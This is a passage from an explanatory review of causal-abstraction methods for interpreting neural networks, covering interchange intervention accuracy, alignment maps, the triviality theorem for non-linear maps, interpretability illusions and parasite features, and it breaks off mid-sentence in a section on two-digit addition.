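A score of 70 per cent could mean that the network follows the algorithm with occasional errors, that it follows the algorithm on most inputs and does something else on the rest, or that the algorithm is wrong for every input but often predicts the right output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether such an analysis is "mostly successful" or "completely misleading".

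They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs, and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to test seven small algorithms at each layer. Each algorithm has one intermediate variable: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the full sum. Up to layer 4, DAS could locate each number. By layer 11, it could locate only the full sum. In between, the accuracy of the other six algorithms changed gradually, and none of them was fully accurate. Among the sums of two numbers, the first plus the second was the most accurate, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right.

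Pîslar and colleagues suspected that a middle layer is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. To test this, they divided the inputs among several algorithms:

1. Run every swap between every pair of inputs, in both directions, for each algorithm.
2. For each algorithm, build up a group of inputs, starting with those that succeed most often, for as long as the average accuracy within the group stays above a chosen threshold.
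3. Keep the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with what is left.
4. Assign any remaining inputs to the algorithm whose variable is the full sum, which makes no claim about the steps in between.

The strength of the hypothesis is the share of inputs that are assigned a more specific algorithm. Raising the required accuracy lowers the strength. At layer 7, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than any single one when the required accuracy was 90 per cent or more, but had no advantage at 80 per cent.

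A second task, with 64 possible inputs, was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (true and not false)". When 100 per cent accuracy was required, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination of algorithms covered 75 per cent and another covered 88 per cent.

A dead neuron could achieve part of this coverage. If a variable has the same value on every input in a group, no swap within the group should change anything, so even a dead neuron passes. For a true-or-false variable, such a group can contain half of all inputs. A second algorithm with another true-or-false variable can cover half of the remainder. A dead neuron could therefore reach 75 per cent with two algorithms, and of the figures above, only the 88 per cent is higher.

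In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to find out where and why a hypothesis fails. They draw a graph with one node per input and connect two inputs if swaps succeed in both directions. They then search for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict a new input's bucket, which guards against groups that formed by chance.

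Their first test used a GPT-2 small model trained to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$$

where each of $o_1$ to $o_3$ says whether two particular tokens are the same or different. DAS found an apparent location for the answer $o_5$ partway through the network, with an IIA of about 78 per cent. The buckets separated inputs where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false from those where it is true. When it is false, $o_5$ equals $o_3$, so a location that holds only $o_3$ looks like one that holds the answer.

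The score fits this explanation. Suppose each of $o_1$ to $o_3$ is true half the time, and the location holds only $o_3$. If $o_3$ is true on the source, the swap always gives the predicted output. If $o_3$ is false there, the swap gives the predicted output only when "$o_1$ and $o_2$" has the same value on both inputs, which happens 5/8 of the time. The expected score is ½ + ½ × 5/8, or 81 per cent, close to the observed 78. The failures were evidence of a missing variable, not noise. After adding "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the algorithm and repeating the procedure, Li and colleagues recovered the whole formula step by step.

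Li and colleagues also returned to the hypothesis that a model retrieves an item from a list using its position, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found to work best near the ends. In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, with ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer", only 24 per cent of all pairs of inputs were connected. The buckets also showed the hypothesis working best near the ends, although no one had looked for that pattern. When Li and colleagues selected only questions about the first three groups or the last one, IIA was 90 per cent. Selecting inputs with a classifier that read the model's internal features raised it to 98 per cent. These scores are informative because most swaps between different positions should change the answer.

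Li and colleagues' third result is weaker evidence than it looks. A subspace that was supposed to hold the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. The procedure found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. But replacing one English-speaking city's language with another's should leave the answer as "English", and swapping the value of a dead neuron would also leave it unchanged. They conclude that the subspace preserves only coarse distinctions between languages. The high scores within the buckets don't show that it preserves even those, and the failures between languages are more informative.

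### Why the score alone doesn't set a threshold

The definition of approximate abstraction includes a cutoff, $\eta$, but Geiger and colleagues leave its value open. Méloux and colleagues chose cutoffs for their benchmark. After rescaling, a metric should give an error of at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for an invalid one. They could set these cutoffs because they already knew which explanations were valid, but nobody knows this for a trained language model.

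A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation, because a less specific hypothesis can score higher. In the addition task, the algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the full sum scored 100 per cent at every layer, including early layers where the model hadn't added anything yet. DAS could use 256 dimensions, which was enough to carry everything about the input that affected the answer. The algorithms that scored lower at layer 7 were more specific about the calculation.

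The acceptable error also depends on what the explanation is for. Beckers and colleagues point out that the ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful for predicting and controlling them. An explanation that fails on 5 per cent of swaps might be good enough for choosing which part of a network to study next, but not for a safety monitor if those failures are concentrated in the cases the monitor is meant to catch.

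Finally, a threshold has to separate the proposed algorithm from its rivals. In the logic task, Pîslar and colleagues considered one method that evaluates the expression inside the brackets first, and another that first uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside. At a threshold of 80 per cent accuracy, every candidate variable from both methods covered all 64 inputs, so both explanations would have passed.

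## Can a flexible enough alignment map fit any algorithm to any network?

Even a score of 100 per cent doesn't always separate an algorithm from its rivals, because the score also depends on the map class, the set of translations that the researcher allows. Rotations form a small class. Sutter and colleagues considered the class of all invertible functions and proved that, under five assumptions, it lets any algorithm for a task score 100 per cent on any network that does the same task.

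The theorem concerns the test as researchers normally run it. In this form, each layer has its own translation, and each high-level variable has its own cell among the translated activations. The experimenter inserts only values that an input or an earlier swap can produce.

### The five assumptions

1. The possible inputs can form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of text, which consists of finite strings of tokens, and of digital images.
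2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network choose it as the clear winner.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each high-level variable can have its own neuron, in an order compatible with the algorithm's, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
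5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability one, provided its numbers have unlimited precision. The proof considers all the token positions in a layer together, so two prompts can still have identical activations up to the word where they diverge. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail if a language model's last layer has too few dimensions to make every token in the vocabulary a possible top choice, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

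The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that agree with the network on ordinary inputs. Every method of sorting, however strange, would fit a network that sorts lists, but an algorithm that adds numbers would not.

### Three inputs and nine points

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network outputs whether two shapes match and has only three possible inputs. One of its layers has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The rest of the network outputs "yes" if $h_1$ is positive and "no" otherwise, and does not use $h_2$.

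| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: square, square | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2: square, triangle | −1 | 2 | no |
| 3: triangle, triangle | 1 | 3 | yes |

The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, $V$, which holds the first shape. Mapping $V$ to this layer implies that the layer stores the first shape and that the network compares it with the second shape afterwards. This is false, because the network has already finished the comparison by this layer and only reads off the answer.

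To make the algorithm pass anyway, we can choose a translation that sends the activations for input 1 to the point (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and those for input 3 to (3, 3). The first coordinate is the cell for $V$, with a value map that maps 1 and 2 to "square" and 3 to "triangle". The second coordinate is unmapped. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, so it can also create six mixed points, such as (3, 1).

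No input produces a mixed point, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. For each mixed point, we work out the answer the algorithm requires, then pick any unused activations that make the network give that answer.

| Base | Source | Mixed point | The algorithm compares | Required answer | Chosen $(h_1, h_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (2, 1) | square, square | yes | (1, 4) |
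| 1 | 3 | (3, 1) | triangle, square | no | (−1, 5) |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 2) | square, triangle | no | (−1, 6) |
| 2 | 3 | (3, 2) | triangle, triangle | yes | (1, 7) |
| 3 | 1 | (1, 3) | square, triangle | no | (−1, 8) |
| 3 | 2 | (2, 3) | square, triangle | no | (−1, 9) |

The nine points now correspond to nine different settings of the neurons, and we can pair up the rest of the plane in any way that keeps the translation invertible. Every swap succeeds, but the network still never compares $V$ with anything, since we made those comparisons when we filled in the table.

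No linear translation could pass this test with $V$ in a single coordinate. Under a linear translation, each input has a fixed number, and a swap changes $h_1$ by the source's number minus the base's number. So the change for base 2 and source 3 must equal the change for base 2 and source 1 plus the change for base 1 and source 3. Given the required answers, the first of those two changes is at most +1 and the second is at most −1, so their sum is at most 0. But changing the answer for base 2 to "yes" with source 3 requires a change of more than +1.

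The general proof uses the same trick and needs each of the assumptions. Since different inputs have different activations, the translation can give every input its own value in every coordinate. After a swap, the cell identifies the source and the leftover coordinate identifies the base, and together they determine the algorithm's answer. There is always an unused setting of the activations that gives this answer, because a list of inputs creates only a list of mixed points, whereas a continuous region of activations leads to each answer. Without a swap, translating the activations and then translating them back changes nothing, so the network itself must already produce the right answer.

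When an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof builds the translations one layer at a time and keeps a record of the earlier variables in the leftover coordinates. This works only if activations created by swaps also stay distinct as they pass through later layers.

### Can training find such a map?

The proof fills in a table that may be infinite, and nothing guarantees that gradient descent would find anything like it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps from three classes. For the identity class, they left the neurons as they are and searched for the best sets of them. The orthogonal class is the one DAS uses. The third class consists of reversible networks, which are neural networks with an exact inverse. Adding layers or widening them makes these networks more flexible.

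They began with hierarchical equality, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons that was over 99 per cent accurate. Each object was a list of four random numbers. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones. With orthogonal maps, IIA for the two equalities fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier work with DAS had found. With ten-layer reversible networks as the maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The drop, which might suggest that the equalities are available early and then fade, therefore depends on the class of map used.

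When the same network had random weights, before any training, the most flexible maps still reached an IIA of over 80 per cent for the algorithm with both equalities, on a test where guessing gives about 50 per cent. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached similar scores.

One algorithm, which copies the first object and compares everything later, stayed near 50 per cent with all three classes of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason for the low score. When they trained the reversible network on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted them with over 99 per cent accuracy. With the full 1.28 million, it couldn't get above 55 per cent even on the swaps it had trained on. They concluded that the problem was the map's limited capacity rather than missing information.

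Their distance measurements support this. They compared the closest pairs of inputs that agree on both equalities with the closest pairs that don't. Among the raw inputs, the pairs that agree were about half as far apart. By the third layer, they were about 45 times closer together. The network kept the objects' identity only as tiny differences, which a map would have to magnify enormously. A map built from a reversible network of limited size can therefore still fail to fit some algorithms, but whether it fails may depend on its size.

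### Two algorithms for one formula

In an appendix, Sutter and colleagues test whether flexible maps find real variables or invent them, using networks that they trained to follow a chosen algorithm. The task has three pairs of objects. Write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for whether the first, second and third pairs match. The answer is

$$(A \text{ and } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and } C) \;=\; B \text{ and } (A \text{ or } C)$$

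The left side suggests an algorithm that stores "$A$ and $B$" and "$B$ and $C$", while the right side suggests one that stores $B$ and "$A$ or $C$". The two algorithms always give the same answer, but swapping their stored values affects them differently.

One network learned to store the variables from the left side in particular neurons of its second layer. At that layer, orthogonal maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect score and its rival about 75 per cent. A second network did the same with the variables from the right side, and the scores were perfect and about 65 per cent. When the maps were reversible networks, which are more flexible, the correct algorithm still scored well, but its rival scored almost as well in the first case and equally well in the second. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the problem arises in practice.

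### Aligning language models that can't do the task

For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Pythia is a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the algorithm outputs the other person's name. In the prompt about the mango, Kristi is the second person named, so the algorithm outputs "Juana". Scoring covers only the two names, so random guessing is right half the time.

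Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the translated dimensions at the middle layer. Reversible networks reached 100 per cent IIA on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, but scored lower than on the same models with random weights. The researchers suspect that small models' activations become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

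The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, but its construction explains how they can pass. A network's own mistakes are unavoidable only when the base and the source are the same input. Any other swap can produce a mixed point, where the translation can give the right answer even if the network gets the base input wrong.

The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, even those before step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of orthogonal maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to 100 per cent only once the model was fully trained.

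These results weren't completely reliable. When the experimenters trained five versions of this model from different random starts, they failed to align one of the five, even though it had learned the task. They think they may not have tuned the map's training well enough. In some runs the map made no progress for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly, so a failed search is weak evidence that no map exists.

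### The dilemma, and its precedent in probing

A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe a case from work on small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector holds the symbol and its size holds the position, so one line can carry the same symbol at two positions. With non-linear maps, the researcher could find such a variable, but could also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. *Parasite Features* shows that using only linear maps doesn't fully remove the risk of finding unused variables.

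One compromise would be to prefer the simplest map that scores well, but nobody has a principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. It is unclear, for example, whether a one-layer reversible network that scores 99 per cent is better evidence than a rotation that scores 90. In the Pythia experiment, Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear maps because those maps' scores rose as the model learned the task, but they admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

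Researchers had already faced this problem with probes, the classifiers that predict a variable from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated way, while a powerful one may compute the variable itself, or memorise it, and so succeed on activations that contain little more than the raw input. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed remedies, none of which settled the debate. These include checking how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy at each level of complexity, and penalising it for the length of its description.

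Interventions test whether the network uses an activation, rather than whether a probe can read something from it. The theorem shows why passing this test isn't enough when the alignment map is unrestricted. A powerful probe can only do extra computation when reading activations, but an alignment map also writes the swapped values back into the network. In the example with three inputs, the network's behaviour changed as predicted because the map itself identified the source and the base, computed the algorithm's answer, and wrote in activations that led to that answer.

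### What the proof leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting, since it relies on perfect knowledge of the network and of every hidden state.

The table for three inputs doesn't extend to a fourth. Adding a triangle followed by a square creates seven new points, six of them mixed, and the table contains no information about where to send them. A map based on a real copy of the first shape would handle the new swaps without changes.

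An experiment on names suggests that testing whether a map generalises can expose a false match. In the main test on Pythia, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, reversible networks no longer aligned the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, reversible networks still scored 100 per cent, and orthogonal maps scored fairly well. The earlier perfect score on random weights had apparently depended on seeing the same names in training.

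However, success on new examples of the same kind isn't enough. All the main scores came from data the maps hadn't trained on, including the score of over 80 per cent on the untrained equality network. The theorem can't explain these scores, because a lookup table wouldn't generalise at all, and Sutter and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. In the experiment with two algorithms for one formula, the wrong algorithm also passed on new swaps. The test on names was more informative because the new data differed from the old in a way that shouldn't have affected the algorithm.

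### Does a rock implement every automaton?

Philosophers of mind had a version of this argument decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. In an appendix to a 1988 book, Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary open physical system realises every finite automaton, a simple kind of machine that steps through a fixed set of states. The proof, which Shagrir discusses in a paper on theories of implementation, relies on relabelling. Suppose a machine alternates between states P and Q. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states at the first and third moments "P" and those at the second and fourth "Q". The rock then goes through P, Q, P, Q, as the machine does.

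Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that the proof fails but exposes the lack of a good account of implementation. The labels cover only what the rock did, not what it would have done if the machine had received a different input. On Chalmers's own account, a system implements a given automaton only if it has separate parts with matching causal relations, which is a very strong constraint.

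In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that over a limited period, every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. Shagrir argued that the available theories, including Chalmers's, still allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once.

The theorem about neural networks is harder to dismiss than Putnam's argument about the rock, because it meets requirements of the kind Chalmers imposed. Each high-level variable has its own part of the translated network, and the match covers what would happen under every swap as well as what did happen. Geiger and colleagues call it an even stronger triviality argument for this reason. It is weaker in one respect, because the network must already solve the task, whereas the rock didn't have to do anything in particular.

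### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the result that, with no restriction on the translations, every network meeting the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They don't think this makes their definition of implementation useless, because a researcher can still use the map to find exactly which changes to the network will produce the behaviour that the algorithm predicts. The map therefore gives perfect control, at least in principle. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation.

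Their example is the earlier circuit for hierarchical equality that has no component for the second pair alone. It computes only $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$, the final answer, but a translation can create the missing value:

$$Y_1 = D_1, \qquad Y_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$$

For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "no", then the second pair can't match, so $Y_2$ is correctly false. With this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results. But to set $Y_1$ to false without changing $Y_2$, we have to set $D_1$ to false and also replace the rule for $D_2$ with "the second pair doesn't match", a comparison that the circuit never makes on its own.

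Many people would say that the circuit doesn't really use this algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this reaction is about explanation, not implementation. They argue that if we cared only about one network on one fixed set of inputs, we could hardly ask for more than the map provides. But researchers usually see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, on tasks whose boundaries are often vague, and want to predict the rest, including how the network will behave after further training.

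They imagine a child who can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child solves the task by checking each pair and comparing the results, the same procedure should work for arrows straight away. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or was true only of shapes and faces. A contrived map gives no reason to expect success on arrows, even if it was perfect on everything tested so far.

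They also say that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn the required maps even with multi-layer reversible networks, and take this as a sign of how contrived the maps are. The reversible networks did fail on the algorithm that copies the first object, but they learned nearly perfect maps for the two equalities and for indirect object identification. The difficulty of learning a map therefore can't be what separates good explanations from bad ones.

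They suggest that an algorithm is more likely to predict new behaviour if the parts that carry it are native to how the network works. This somewhat supports linear maps, because later layers can easily read information stored along a direction. But they expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

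## Does restricting the map to linear subspaces prevent false passes?

A linear map can't store a separate answer for every pair of inputs, which is the method used in the theorem to show that non-linear maps can make any algorithm fit. But a linear map can still give a false pass in a simpler way, by combining two directions that are unrelated when the network runs normally.

### Two directions joined by a diagonal

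Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first, $h_1$, is −1 on some inputs and 1 on others, but has no effect on later layers. The second, $h_2$, would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input. The base activations are (−1, 0) and the source activations are (1, 0).

| What we swap | Activations afterwards | Does the output move? |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (1, 0) | No |
| $h_2$ | (−1, 0) | No |
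| Both neurons | (1, 0) | No |
| The diagonal direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | Yes |

The difference between the two runs is (2, 0). Its component along the diagonal is (1, 1), and adding this to the base gives (0, 1). The swap has therefore changed the second neuron, which is normally constant, because the runs differed in the first neuron, which has no effect on the output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. In their terms, $h_1$ is causally disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. They also give a small network in which the trick produces a perfect score. The network copies a number $x$ to its output using three hidden neurons:

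$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad O = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal. But if we swap along the diagonal of $h_1$ and $h_2$, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. The output matches the source for every other pair of numbers too. An algorithm that stores the input in a variable and then outputs it therefore gets an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent at a location that leaves out $h_3$.

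The MLPs in a transformer have many spare dimensions that make this possible. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons feeding into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a diagonal in almost any MLP that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream, even if the MLP plays no part in the task.

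### The evidence from GPT-2

They looked for one in indirect object identification. The variable was whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause, which GPT-2 small computes in attention heads in layers 7 and 8. Earlier circuit work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

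Their main measure was the percentage by which a swap reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the repeated one. At 100 per cent the gap is gone, and above that the repeated name scores higher on average, which is the intended result. They also counted how often the answer flipped.

| What they swapped | MLP: gap reduced by | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: gap reduced by | Residual stream: answers flipped |
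|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 0% | 124% | 55% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 4% | 141% | 75% |
| DAS direction without its ignored part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63% |
| Ignored part alone | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0.4% |

For the MLP, the "ignored part" is the part of the direction that the next matrix multiplication maps to zero. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so for the residual-stream direction they used the part that the three main name-copying heads ignore. The MLP direction's effect depends heavily on its ignored part, while the residual-stream direction's effect hardly does. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction with an even stronger effect.

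In a second experiment, on facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, swapping along one MLP direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated the effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. This offered an explanation for why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, had worked even in layers that didn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in many layers such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction, and that this intervention also fails without its ignored part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

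### Is it wrong to use directions that the next layer ignores?

The developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, point out that in the copying network, even $h_3$ fails the check of removing the ignored part. The output reads the hidden layer only along (0, 2, 1), so the direction of $h_3$ splits into two pieces:

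$$(0, 0, 1) = \underbrace{(0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8)}_{\text{ignored}} + \underbrace{(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)}_{\text{read}}$$

If we repeat the swap from 5 into 1 using only the second piece, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only a fifth of the effect remains. The one neuron that really carries the signal therefore looks illusory by this check.

The result depends on whether the second piece is first rescaled to length one. Rescaling restores the full effect of $h_3$, giving an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make $h_3$ look even worse. It also restores the full effect of the illusory diagonal, because both affect the output along the same line. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. Either way, the check can't pick out the faithful direction in this network.

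They argue more generally that a network's activations on real inputs usually vary partly along directions that the next layer ignores. A direction that follows this natural variation will therefore have an ignored part too, which is not suspicious. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer makes the diagonal the faithful direction. They defend the distinction for real models because a similar rotation there would have to mix an MLP's activations with those of the residual stream.

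Wu and colleagues also think the experiments are weak. They interpret a 4 per cent flip rate as a failure to find anything, and in their own rerun DAS scored about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. The gap between the two names' scores can also halve without changing any answers, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In the experiments on facts, each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so the result supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

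By the usual standard of IIA, the MLP direction is not a false pass. Makelov and colleagues argue that it still matters, because several components often contribute to the same task, and three with this much influence would together change the answer. The result with random weights is harder to explain away, because a direction that works just as well in an MLP whose weights were never trained can't tell us what the trained MLP learned.

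### Activations that no input produces

The diagonal swap also creates activations, such as (0, 1), that never occur in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is common. If the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. With enough swaps, this happens for any shape other than a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In the paper's tests on real models, three popular kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, all moved activations away from their natural distribution.

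Some of these departures are harmless. The change may lie in directions that have no effect, or later layers may use only the sign of a value, so an unfamiliar combination of sizes makes no difference.

Others activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues build a small circuit that adds up three neurons and outputs "A" if the total is positive. They take an input from class B and add the average difference between the two classes, a common way to steer a model. The total rises from 0 to 0.5 and the output changes to "A". But the whole increase comes from the third neuron, which is zero on every natural input. Someone who checked only the output would count this as a success.

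The side effects can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, the same altered activations give "A" when a separate context signal is below 0.75. Above 0.75, they give a third answer, "C", even at signal strengths that would never produce "C" in a normal run.

A route that exists only during the swap is a serious problem for the claim that the network normally reaches its answer this way. The weaker claim, that changing these activations changes the answer, holds whichever neurons produce the change.

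Grant and colleagues added a training penalty that pulls swapped activations towards the average of natural ones with the same high-level values. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced departures from natural activations without lowering IIA. In an artificial task, maps trained with the penalty alone also transferred better to classes not used in training. They caution that smaller departures make hidden routes less likely but don't rule them out.

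### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, in which neither direction has to be inactive. They begin with a thought experiment in which a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and an added neuron records whether the subject is male or female. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so the model's behavior doesn't change. But an alignment map can combine the neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping "man" for "woman" along the combined direction then changes "is" to "are", although gender doesn't affect verbs in this model.

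Instead of the extra neuron, a real model needs only a discriminative direction, which clearly separates two classes of input, and a steering direction, along which a large enough push changes the output in the desired way. The researchers call the combination a parasite feature if the two directions operate independently in the model and only the map connects them. They admit that "independently" is hard to define, but suggest that either of two signs is enough: the directions concern unrelated concepts, or moving along one doesn't affect how the model responds to the other.

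A linear map can connect the two because it may read along one direction and write along another. When the swap involves a single translated coordinate, it has the form

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w$$

where $r$ is the direction it reads, $w$ is the direction it writes, and $r \cdot w = 1$. Suppose the discriminative direction $d$ and the steering direction $s$ are perpendicular and have length one. If we set $r = d$ and $w = d + ks$, any difference between the inputs along $d$ moves the base $k$ times as far along $s$.

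The factor $k$ must be large enough for a swap between classes to change the output, and small enough for a swap within a class to leave it alone. Measure positions from the centre of the data, and let

- $D$ be the least distance of any input from zero along $d$, with the two classes on opposite sides;
- $p$ be the largest difference along $d$ between two inputs of the same class;
- $S$ be the distance along $s$ beyond which the output is always "true" on one side and "false" on the other;
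- $m$ be the furthest that any input lies from zero along $s$;
- $g$ be the smallest distance between any input and a threshold at $S$ or $-S$.

Swaps between classes work if $2Dk > m + S$, and swaps within a class are safe if $pk < g$. A suitable $k$ exists when

$$\frac{g}{p} > \frac{m + S}{2D}$$

For example, let $D = 1$, $p = 0.2$, $m = 0.5$, $S = 2$ and $g = 1.5$. Any $k$ between 1.25 and 7.5 works. With $k = 2$, a swap between classes moves the base by at least 4, which is well past the threshold, while a swap within a class moves it by at most 0.4.

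The first theorem in *Parasite Features* states that under this condition, some invertible linear map makes the algorithm pass. The proof also needs the network's own answer to agree with the algorithm already, because a swap within a class keeps that answer. This requirement isn't among the stated assumptions.

Rotations are more restricted because they must read and write along the same directions and can't amplify anything. If $d$ and $s$ are perpendicular, a rotation can turn at most half of a difference along $d$ into movement along $s$, however many dimensions the swap includes. The diagonal in the first example reaches this limit, turning a difference of 2 into a movement of 1. In the example with $D = 1$, half the difference is at most 1.2, which isn't enough to reach the threshold.

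A second theorem therefore has stricter conditions. $D$ must exceed $m + S$, and the variation within each class, summed over both directions, must be less than $2g$. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way. Adding them gives the stated result.) A rotation can still produce a parasite, but only if the classes are very far apart compared with the push needed to change the output.

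### Making gender control the verb

The researchers tested this on pythia-1b, a language model that handles both gender and number correctly. In their deliberately absurd algorithm, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Every subject was singular, as in "The woman next to the counter".

They compared ordinary rotations with a slightly larger class of maps. Maps in the larger class apply a rotation, then a linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates, and swap the first of the two. They trained the maps on the residual stream at the last token of the subject. The larger class gave strong control over the verb on held-out sentences, with the best results at layer 4. Rotations had some effect but were less consistent.

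This is clear evidence that a linear map can join two unrelated features, but it isn't quite a false pass. Without any swap, the model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", whereas the algorithm predicts "are", so a test that included ordinary runs would reject the algorithm. This disagreement didn't affect the maps' training because the target for two sentences with subjects of the same gender was no change.

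Another experiment used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The researchers made the topic, entertainment or food, control whether Llama-3.1-8B called the sentiment positive or negative. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training, a swap between topics made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. Testing on new words doesn't expose a parasite, because the two directions it joins are general features of the model. Testing on new names did expose the false matches that non-linear maps found in untrained Pythia models.

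### The carry in two-digit addition

The carry experiment is more worrying, because people might reasonably believe that a network uses this algorithm. To add 27 and 64, you add the ones digits to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. *MIB* includes this carry as a variable to locate. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, a successful swap should change the answer from 91 to 81.

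Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, so its answers nearly always match the algorithm's on ordinary inputs. But according to *Parasite Features*, the benchmark's results show that rotations can't align the carry with this model. The slightly larger class of maps succeeded, and did best at layer 20. Judged by IIA alone, the model would seem to represent the carry in a way that rotations are too limited to capture.

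The researchers then checked whether the model depends on the two-dimensional subspace that the map found. Removing it only lowered accuracy on addition from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average. The model therefore barely depends on the subspace, even though the subspace can control the answer. This isn't conclusive, since language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

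A second check was to ask for nonsense. For any number $n$, we can write an algorithm that gets every sum right:

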